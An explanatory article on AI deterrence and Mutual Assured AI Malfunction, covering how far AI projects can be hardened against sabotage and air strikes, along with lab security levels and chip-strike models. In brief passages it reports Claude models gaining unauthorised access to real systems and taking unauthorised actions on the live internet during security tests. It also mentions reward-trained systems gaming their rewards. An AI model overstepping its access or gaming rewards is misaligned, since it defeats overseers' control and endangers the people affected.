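# Hardened AI Projects and the Shift from Sabotage to Threats of Major War

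## What are AI deterrence and hardening?

AI deterrence is the use of threats by one state to discourage another from building dangerously powerful AI. The threat may be to disable the project or to punish the state behind it. Hardening means protecting an AI project so that attacks on it fail or do little damage. The AI in question may be artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match or exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks, and a few researchers think it already exists. Superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it.

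Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China because they lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons. It also describes Russia as a state that cannot compete in AI and may therefore have more reason to disrupt everyone else's work. A state can threaten a rival's project at fairly low risk only while the project is easy to wreck. If hacking and sabotage stop working, the remaining options are bombing, general war or the threat of nuclear punishment. Analysts disagree about whether being left with these options would make governments more violent or more cautious.

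### Why a state might fear a rival's project

One fear is that the project will succeed, because a state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries, defines this advantage strictly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

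Such a lead is usually expected to come from AI that does AI research. Once AI systems can design their successors with little human help, each generation speeds up work on the next, and a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an intelligence recursion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that the United States or China could pull far ahead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that today's gap is a poor guide, because a recursion would let the leader scale up its research before the other side had started a recursion of its own.

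The lead would matter most if it allowed one state to disarm another's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the methods that worry people, such as AI that locates submarines and mobile missile launchers for a first strike, or a missile defence that lets nothing through. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which supports AI deterrence, concedes that undermining nuclear deterrence is "a high bar". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could easily leave dozens of warheads ready for use.

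Yet Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. This expectation matters more for deterrence than what is technically possible, because a government that thinks its arsenal is about to become useless will act on that belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

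The other fear is that the project succeeds but its owner cannot control the superintelligence it builds. AI systems trained with rewards often find unintended ways to earn them, and a superintelligence might pursue goals that harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. The danger would cross borders, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the racing state's allies to be alarmed. This fear is also harder to calm through diplomacy. A leading state could promise not to use superintelligence against its rivals, although Delaney finds it difficult to imagine a promise that would still bind the state once it no longer had to fear anyone. Even a sincere promise would not protect rivals if the owner could not control the system.

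Neither fear has to lead to a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence may well dismiss it as science fiction.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a strategy based on these fears. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, and the threat would lead both to hold back. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attack because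 each could destroy the other in retaliation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in TIME the same week, gives an example in which Beijing overtakes the American laboratories and nears a superintelligence that improves itself, and Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to stop it.

The proposal contains a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable. Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, assuming the United States leads in AI. China must expect disempowerment (about 70 percent likely), it must then attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives roughly 25 percent. This treats the steps as largely independent, which is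 generous, since Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the hostile measures in an escalation ladder, ordered from mildest to most severe. The bottom rung is espionage, which does no damage. Every later step depends on it, because a state must be able to tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats mutual observation as crucial to the scheme and argues that observing rivals is a bigger problem than the scheme's designers acknowledge.

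The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run so that the finished model performs badly and its developers may not know why. Overt cyberattacks are more severe. The attacker accepts that the victim will notice, and might shut down a data center's cooling or the power plant that feeds it. Physical strikes on data centers or power plants are the next step up. The most severe step is broader hostilities, which can spread to targets unrelated to AI.

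Delaney describes the upper part of the ladder in more detail, adding frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high above the continental United States. The electromagnetic pulse from such a detonation would destroy electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks each measure is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

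A ladder also lets states communicate. Nobody has agreed in advance on exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, although Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. A state that begins with small attacks can show its rival its limit and leave time to bargain before anything worse happens.

The idea of striking data centers predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 op-ed in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI and said its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data center from the air. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort and calls for force to stop once the threat is gone. Both describe a limited strike, which is a physical attack on one or a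 few facilities that is meant to stay short of general war. However, the target country may not understand that the strike is limited. Delaney observes that China seemingly cannot launch its long-range missiles at the United States in a way Americans would recognise as non-nuclear.

### Denial and punishment

A state can deter an action in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail. If Chinese hackers could ruin any American training run that came close to superintelligence, Washington would have little reason to pay for the attempt. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States make a threat of this kind by committing in advance to economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for any state that steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure.

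MAD deters by threatening punishment, since nuclear retaliation does not undo the attack that provoked it, while the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder work by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference in reply to critics who ask how the victim of a secret cyberattack would know whom to blame, or how a state could be sure of striking back. They answer that the saboteur acts before the project is finished, and that a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not anyone could trace it.

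Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified a weakness in denial. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still affects a state determined to race, which must spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research and may switch to less risky methods. Their reply supports using denial to slow a project, but it does not show that denial would stop a state that thought it had a fair chance of completing one.

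Punishment avoids that difficulty because it puts something other than the project at risk, but it is more demanding for the state making the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence requires: red lines that the deterring state can monitor and has communicated clearly, the ability and will to carry out the threat, a large enough threat, and a target that weighs costs and benefits as expected. Credibility, the target's belief that a threat can and will be carried out, depends on both ability and will. Threatening to bomb a nuclear power's territory takes a great deal more resolve than a secret cyberattack, which requires skill but relatively little resolve. This is particularly true for compellence, which means using threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing.

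Hardening is itself a form of deterrence by denial, aimed at would-be saboteurs. When it succeeds, a rival can no longer block the AI project through sabotage but can still punish the state behind it.

### Three degrees of hardening

A frontier data center, the kind that trains the most advanced models, has specialised chips worth billions of dollars, a very large electricity supply, cooling equipment, and cables that link the chips to one another and the site to the outside world. Training keeps the chips working together for weeks or months, and a failure in the power, cooling or network can halt it. Training produces a file of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned. A developer who keeps a copy elsewhere still has the model if the data center is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware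 for months or years. In September 2025 they described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax.

The mildest degree of hardening is against sabotage. The developer vets staff, isolates the machines from outside networks and checks training runs for tampering. These measures stop covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks, but not missiles. They also make espionage harder, since spies and saboteurs get in by many of the same routes.

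Hardening against limited strikes means that the project also survives a physical attack on one or a few facilities. Its owner might bury the data center, defend it against missiles, give it a protected power supply, or spread the training over many sites so that no single hit would stop the project. An attacker would then have to strike more widely and keep striking. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how the delay from attacks depends on the share of a country's computing power destroyed, whether the strikes are persistent or happen once, and whether the attacker also hits the supply chain. A sustained bombing campaign against a great power's homeland is major war, even if all the targets are connected with AI.

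Hardening against large conventional attack would let the project outlast that campaign. This extreme case is useful mainly because it isolates the nuclear question. The hardening may not protect against indirect use of nuclear weapons, because Delaney expects that a few detonations in the upper atmosphere would damage the power grid and electronic circuits enough to set AI development back by years.

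A project can have some of these protections without the others. For example, a rival could still bribe an engineer at a project housed in a bunker. But a rival will use the easiest method that still works, so each degree of hardening helps only if the project already has the milder protections. Each degree in the table therefore includes those protections too.

| Hostile measure | Hardened against sabotage | Hardened against limited strikes | Hardened against large conventional attack |
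|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Covert sabotage | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overt cyberattack | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Strikes on a few data centers or power plants | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Sustained conventional attack on the project | Works | Works | Fails |
| Nuclear attack on the project | Works | Works | May work |
| Threats against non-AI assets | Available | Available | Available |

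Real defences would let more attacks through than this, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to make a developer much slower and less competitive. The last row holds however good the defences are, because protecting an AI project leaves the state's cities, ports and satellites as exposed as before. In their original paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if a state buries its project, its rivals could threaten assets outside AI instead. This would change MAIM from a threat of denial into a threat of punishment.

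### Two predictions

Some analysts conclude that hardening raises the stakes of every crisis. A rival that has lost milder options, such as spoiling a training run as a warning, must accept the project or do something drastic. It must also choose with less information, because its spies have lost access too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a secretive and heavily hardened race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation", and they would take a state's decision to fortify its project while refusing to negotiate as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Delaney argues that anyone who favours MAIM should leave AI projects short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because states that can still hack a data center have less need to bomb it.

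Others expect fewer threats when the available options are more drastic. A government willing to approve a deniable cyberattack may refuse to consider a missile strike, and a rival that knows this may ignore any hint of one. Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided major direct conflict with one another, and Delaney counts fear of escalation among the main reasons why China might leave an American project alone. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On this view, protecting AI projects could increase stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict partly by making the AI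 ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

The disagreement is partly between claims about how severe a crisis would be and claims about how often crises would occur. Hardening could make confrontations over AI rarer but more severe, and the overall risk of war would then depend on which change was larger.

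## How much sabotage can hardening rule out?

Both predictions assume that a developer can harden its project against sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that anyone could do this against a great power. If they are right, a rival would rarely have to choose between going to war and accepting the project. A saboteur can reach a project through its networks, staff, power and cooling, chip supply or building sites, and some of these routes are much easier to close than others.

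### Networks and staff

The strongest defence against hackers is an air gap, which disconnects the machines that train and store the model from all outside networks. An attacker then needs an insider or tampered equipment. Most developers are far from this level of security. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone would let an attacker spy on most AI companies.

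An air gap slows research because staff can no longer work from anywhere or freely bring in outside software and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been trying to find out how much. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity. The roadmap gives no figure for the loss, and Anthropic had not concentrated on the physical security an isolated site would also need. It plans to soon isolate some of the systems that run finished models. Research on new models is probably harder to isolate because the work keeps changing.

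Isolation can also fail through an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured.

Covert sabotage is hard to spot because the results of training are difficult to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. Better records would make it easier to detect. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. A developer that finds tampering can return to a copy of the model saved before the tampering began and lose only the work done since that copy was saved.

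Vetting is the obvious protection against insiders, and it may be the most disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them would drive skilled people abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Even then, some spies would get through. The CIA and the FBI vet their employees intensively, yet Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI each spied for Moscow for years.

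These costs would fall if a project needed fewer people, which may happen as AI does more of the research. But the AI systems would then be insiders too, with wide access and the ability to do damage if an attacker corrupted them.

### Power, chips and construction

The size of a frontier data center makes its electricity supply difficult to protect. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic share, first in its November ranking, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI usually assumes that, for operators such as Amazon, cooling and other equipment add roughly a fifth at peak. It expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be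 within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

An owner can disconnect the power and cooling controls from the internet. Protecting the power supply is harder, because a full backup for a site of this size would amount to a second large power station. A rival could still attack the grid outside the site. But a power cut that breaks nothing only pauses training until the electricity returns. To delay it for longer, the attacker would have to either cut the power repeatedly or damage equipment that takes a long time to replace.

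Chips can be sabotaged before they reach a developer. Their manufacture depends heavily on Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering at chip factories as a method of covert sabotage. A developer can test the chips it receives and keep a stockpile, but the stockpile soon loses much of its value. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A project relying on stored chips could finish its current training run, but it would fall behind any competitor that kept buying new ones. Domestic chip factories would help more, but they take years to build.

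Construction gives a saboteur access before the defences are complete, because contractors and equipment suppliers have to come and go. Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to its goals in October 2026 as its building programme expanded. Secrecy is not much help at this stage, since Epoch AI follows construction from outside using satellite images and permits, and an intelligence agency can do at least as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rival has many months to recruit someone on the site.

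### The case against burial

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data center is impractical. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling for the world's largest supercomputer would be difficult to engineer underground, and refitting the site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively hard. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and saboteurs would have a longer construction period to exploit.

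The paper cites no engineering study for these figures, but Epoch AI's data make the delay look serious. If an ordinary site takes close to two years to build, a buried one would take roughly six to ten. If computing capacity at the largest sites kept doubling every seven months, it would grow roughly a thousandfold before even a six-year bunker opened.

This comparison probably overstates the problem, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so power capacity is growing more slowly than computing capacity. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2,263 megawatts, a little over twice what New Carlisle has now. A bunker built with room to spare might accommodate that growth.

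Heat is a harder problem. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a bunker would have to release more than a gigawatt of it at the surface. The cooling outlets and power lines would remain visible and easy to damage even if the chips were deep underground.

A government that believed its survival was at stake could afford to build underground, though money would not make up for the lost years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of large above-ground sites in the tens of billions of dollars, and burial could multiply that several times. But $500 billion spread over five years would be about a third of 1 percent of annual American economic output, which is around $30 trillion. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent.

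The case against burying a project doesn't settle whether a developer can keep hackers and spies out of one above ground. On that question, Hendrycks and colleagues argue separately that security good enough to stop a superpower would take years of extreme effort and cripple the developer that attempted it.

### Where the laboratories stand

RAND grades the security of AI developers from SL1 to SL5 according to which attackers their systems could withstand. It designed the scale mainly around theft of model weights, but many of the same protections apply to sabotage. An SL3 system can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. An SL4 system should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system "that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of those organisations' top-priority operations.

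*Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in The Attack Surface after a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The Attack Surface is a newsletter from security researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The rating is their judgement, and they publish no audit to support it. It may be too high, because in the April breach unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. Using a model is much less serious than stealing or altering it, but SL3 is supposed to cover weaknesses such as a contractor's access. The same researchers found that some of Anthropic's controls come closer to SL4, including a rule that machines may run only approved programs.

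Published plans stop short of SL5, the top of the scale. AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines AI companies' safety commitments, reports that Google DeepMind recommends about SL4 once humans have largely dropped out of AI research. The blog sees little reason to consider the plan credible. Even if Google DeepMind carried it out, SL4 would be too low for the situation MAIM describes. A rival that thought it was about to lose its independence would make sabotaging the project a top priority, so the developer would need SL5.

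A single company has little incentive to go that far. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* holds that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful competitors put it under time pressure. A government could remove some of this pressure by imposing the same rules on all domestic companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They concluded that legally enforced standards offer the best chance of protecting against foreign states but would also burden developers the most. Such rules would stop American companies from weakening security to get ahead of one another, but they would not constrain a Chinese competitor that accepted more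 risk to move faster.

### AI on both sides of the attack

AI has made hacking faster. The Attack Surface cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. This raises the yearly improvement from less than threefold to at least eightfold. The newsletter also reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that takes a week to install a security update is now exposed for most of that week.

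Benchmarks do not measure what attackers do in practice, but developers have begun to publish cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. It concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, and that it helps them throughout an operation, not just in finding flaws. The models can also act without an attacker's direction. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

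*The AI Security Landscape* (2026), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, is less alarming. It argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend, citing a software engineering test on which researchers in early 2025 predicted a score of 87 percent a year later. The leading models scored around 80 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos. This is weak evidence about hacking, because the test measures ordinary programming and scores near the maximum don't show how much more a model can do. Even a steady trend would not reassure defenders much if it were steep.

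Defenders have gained as well. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, then compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking one or two days where the experts took weeks or months. Filters are different from networks, but a developer that can test its defences this quickly is more likely to repair a weakness before an enemy finds it. OpenAI also supplies vetted defenders with models that have fewer restrictions on security work.

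It is unclear from these results how a hardened laboratory would fare against a state's hackers when both sides use AI. Attackers have the easier task at present, since most companies run large, connected systems with many old flaws. A leading AI project could be an exception, because it would have the most capable AI, possibly months before anyone else, and could use it to check every line of code and every login on an isolated site. Its advantage over a saboteur might therefore be greatest shortly before superintelligence, when a saboteur would most want to get in.

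### The theft-versus-sabotage dilemma

Delaney advises leaving projects short of the highest level of cybersecurity, but thieves could use the same weaknesses as saboteurs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observe that a project must be secure enough to keep its models from non-state actors such as terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, this means at least SL3 but below SL5.

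Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this range. They would protect projects against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against the most capable states. In their view, theft by a superpower is less dangerous than a public leak of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

AI is narrowing the acceptable range. If criminals with AI can do what only intelligence agencies could do a few years ago, a developer needs protection against something like an intelligence agency just to keep criminals out. A rival state would see the same improvements and might reasonably conclude that the developer was trying to shut it out. It also seems unlikely that anyone would leave the gap open on purpose. A company normally fixes the flaws it finds in its systems, and a flaw left open for Chinese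 intelligence is open to anyone else who discovers it.

States could avoid this problem by agreeing on a separate way to stop each other's projects. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals could set up the means of sabotage together, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches alongside inspections. A developer could then defend against thieves as well as it liked, because its rival's ability to stop the project would no longer depend on poor security. But states would need a good deal of trust in the inspections, and the switch would need protection from hackers.

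Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can be repeated, but do not settle the question. A victim learns from every attack it detects. Once Iran knew that the computer worm Stuxnet existed, for example, it could look for it. Saboteurs might therefore eventually run out of usable methods. The speed of AI development helps them, because each new generation of chips, software and buildings brings undiscovered flaws.

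### How far, and for how long

Sabotage will probably remain possible for the next year or two. Anthropic has set July 2027 as the target for a broad improvement in its security, but thinks its AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If an intelligence recursion began that early, a great power could still penetrate the project running it.

A government-backed project with several years to prepare could make remote hacking very difficult and catch most attempts to secretly spoil a model. It would remain exposed to a well-placed insider and to attacks on the power grid or chip factories. These would mostly cause delay, and attacks on infrastructure would be hard to hide. A rival could still use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but could no longer count on them to stop a project at the moment it chose.

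How long the defences must hold depends on how quickly a recursion leads to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years, while David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it could take days or weeks. A rival with several years could make many attempts with steadily better tools, and one would probably succeed, but even imperfect security might be enough for a few weeks. Sabotage could also fail against a poorly protected project if the last step is small. Barnett and Scher point out that large training runs are relatively easy to disrupt, but a small amount of extra training on an existing model could be over before any rival noticed.

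## What would it take to stop a hardened project by force?

A state that can no longer sabotage a rival's AI project has to estimate how much of the project bombs and missiles could destroy, and how long the damage would last. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on each country's AI chips. It estimates that strikes on several dozen sites would set either country back by roughly one to five years, but that a country determined to continue would still reach superintelligence eventually. Attacking that many sites in a great power's homeland is major war, and the smaller attacks in the model achieve little.

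### How the strike model works

The model measures AI development in effective computing power, which counts both a country's chips and the efficiency of its software. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the computation, the country's chips count double. One threshold represents an AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers, and a higher one represents superintelligence. The model shows how long an attack would delay a country from crossing each threshold.

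The starting distribution of chips comes from Epoch AI's data on large computing sites. China begins with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that tighter controls partly cut off its chip imports, chip smuggling and remote use of chips abroad.

The results depend heavily on AI speeding up its own software research, which lets a country with few chips left still make rapid progress. If software improves more slowly, bombing would cause longer delays than the model shows. In the model, the defender also keeps building new data centers on the original schedule. Private investors and insurers would probably pull out after an attack, so the government would have to pay for the construction.

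### From one round of strikes to a continuous campaign

The mildest attack destroys between 50 and 90 percent of a country's existing AI chips in a single round. A few dozen sites hold most of them, because developers have been building ever larger clusters. Yet the attack barely delays superintelligence, because so much new computing power is on its way. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects its stock to triple every year, which means adding 200 units in the first year. If an attack leaves it with 10 units and deliveries continue as planned, it is back to 100 after about seven months. After two years it has 810 units instead of 900, which puts it just over a month behind.

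An attacker could instead destroy the chip factories. Only about ten plants make the most advanced AI chips or package them with their memory. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future supply for years, even if the attack spared the makers of memory chips and chipmaking machines. The longest delay this attack could cause is nearly ten times the longest from hitting data centers alone. But it works only while the country still needs new chips. By the time very powerful AI exists, its developer will already have installed most of the chips it needs for the last steps.

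There are few chip factories to target, but attacking them would have serious political consequences. The most important ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which mainly supplies American developers. An American attack on them would wreck America's own chip supply, and a Chinese attack would be hard to separate from a war over Taiwan.

A medium attack hits both data centers and factories. It adds little to the longest possible delay, but it stays effective later in development, because a country that has lost its installed chips needs the new ones those factories would have delivered.

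In the maximal attack, the attacker destroys the factories and 90 percent of existing chips, then keeps bombing indefinitely, destroying 90 percent of the new chips that come online each month. This causes the longest delays because computing power has diminishing returns, so losing the last chips slows research the most. For example, if research speed rose with the square root of computing power, losing 90 percent of the chips would leave 32 percent of the speed, and losing 99 percent would leave 10 percent. Such a campaign against a nuclear power would also be very hard to end by negotiation.

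The range of one to five years is rough and covers different kinds of attack at different dates. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model, including the maximal one, caused a delay of more than three years. This fits the range if the longer delays come only from earlier attacks. However, the bottom of the range looks too high for the weakest attack. If factory strikes can cause at most about five years of delay, and that is nearly ten times the maximum for data center strikes, then data center strikes can cause at most about six months.

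### Pooling the surviving chips

The defender can recover much of the lost time by giving the surviving chips to one developer. In peacetime, many companies share a country's chips and use a large part of them to serve customers. In the model, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of all surviving and later chips, which the company uses only for AI research. After a medium attack, this cancels nearly all of the delay. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power for research than it would otherwise have had. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the leading US project might therefore speed it up if the blockade frightened the US government into nationalising AI.

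The project can recover this way only if the government has not already pooled its chips. A heavily hardened project would probably be a national one, with priority access to the country's chips before any attack. It would have fewer chips in reserve, so the same strike could set it back further than the model predicts.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation takes the share of chips destroyed as given, so it does not show whether an attacker could destroy them. It leaves out air defences, missed shots and limits on missile stocks. It also ignores that a single site may need several hits on separate halls or grid connections. These omissions make the attack look easier than it would be.

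Other simplifications make an attack look less damaging than it would be. The model covers only attacks on computing power and leaves out the deaths of leading researchers and the general disruption of a war. A government under bombardment might need its electricity, engineers and money for other things, and would struggle to build data centers on schedule.

The model does not include buried data centers either, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Burial would lower the share of chips an attacker could reach, which matters most for the maximal attack because that attack depends on destroying nearly all the chips. Under the same square-root rule, a bunker that protected a fifth of a country's chips would preserve about 45 percent of its research speed even if bombs destroyed the rest.

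An attacker could instead hit the bunker's exposed power lines and cooling outlets. That would stop the work inside without damaging the chips. But the owner could repair them, and the attacker would have to keep striking, so even an attack on a single project could become a long campaign. Bombing the chip factories would still harm the project, unless the owner had already filled the bunker with chips.

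The American AI industry's rapid growth and many sites already give it some protection against limited strikes, even without bunkers. A single company is more exposed if its most important training run depends on one site. Without that site, the company could lose its lead, but another American company might take its place.

### Early and late attacks

An attack does the most damage early, when the case for it is weakest. The attacker has fewer sites to hit, and destroying the chip factories still makes a large difference. But a government would have to start a war based on a forecast, because nobody can yet show that the rival is close to superintelligence, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades.

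Better evidence comes later, perhaps when a rival's models hack far better than any human team or its research suddenly speeds up. By then the rival has installed most of its chips. Because the rival is protected against espionage, the attacker may not learn of the breakthrough until months later, which leaves even less time to act.

The targets may also become harder to identify. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better software, better chips and training across many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for further progress. An attacker that waited until then might find no data center large enough to be worth bombing.

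### The United States and China are unequally placed

China would have more to destroy than the United States would. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a Chinese first strike as almost infeasible, because China would need to hit more sites with a military less able to fight overseas. China also depends on American-designed chips from the factories it would attack, and an American counterstrike could leave it further behind than before.

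The United States could also gain more than China from pooling its chips. *Why America Wins*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world's computing power. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. If the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's total, pooling everything could give its leading project roughly four times as much computing power as before. China's project could grow by half at most, because it already has two-thirds of the country's chips.

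These comparisons make a Chinese attack look unpromising, but not impossible. The Marathon Initiative (2023), a think tank that studies great-power competition, considers Chinese strikes on the American homeland, including those with conventional weapons, an especially concerning threat. Its assessment predates most of the current construction boom and does not show that China could destroy dozens of data centers and keep them out of action, which would be much harder than damaging a few.

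In an attack on China, the United States would have fewer sites to hit and a stronger air force. It would still be bombing a nuclear power with modern air defences, and the model includes no estimate of how many aircraft or missiles that would take.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war between the United States and Iran gave direct evidence of what happens to a large data center under attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply (Fortune, 2026). A fire broke out in the Emirates, and the authorities cut the electricity to a cluster of data centers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain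 damaged in drone strikes*. Water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

Amazon at first expected restoring power to take at least a day. By 3 March it had warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Services were still disrupted on 11 March. Iran struck the sites more than once during the war, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later cited Amazon's status page as showing that a full return to service would take months.

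The attack shows that a few drones can put an unhardened data center out of action for a long time without destroying every chip inside. But an AI developer could move its work elsewhere, so months of repairs at one site need not delay it by months. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones, while data centers in Texas or western China are thousands of kilometres from a rival's launchers.

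Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, see the strikes as part of a broader strategic shift. In a passage quoted by ThreatBeat, they call data centers "key terrain" that commanders must be ready to defend. This is a reasonable conclusion about wartime targets.

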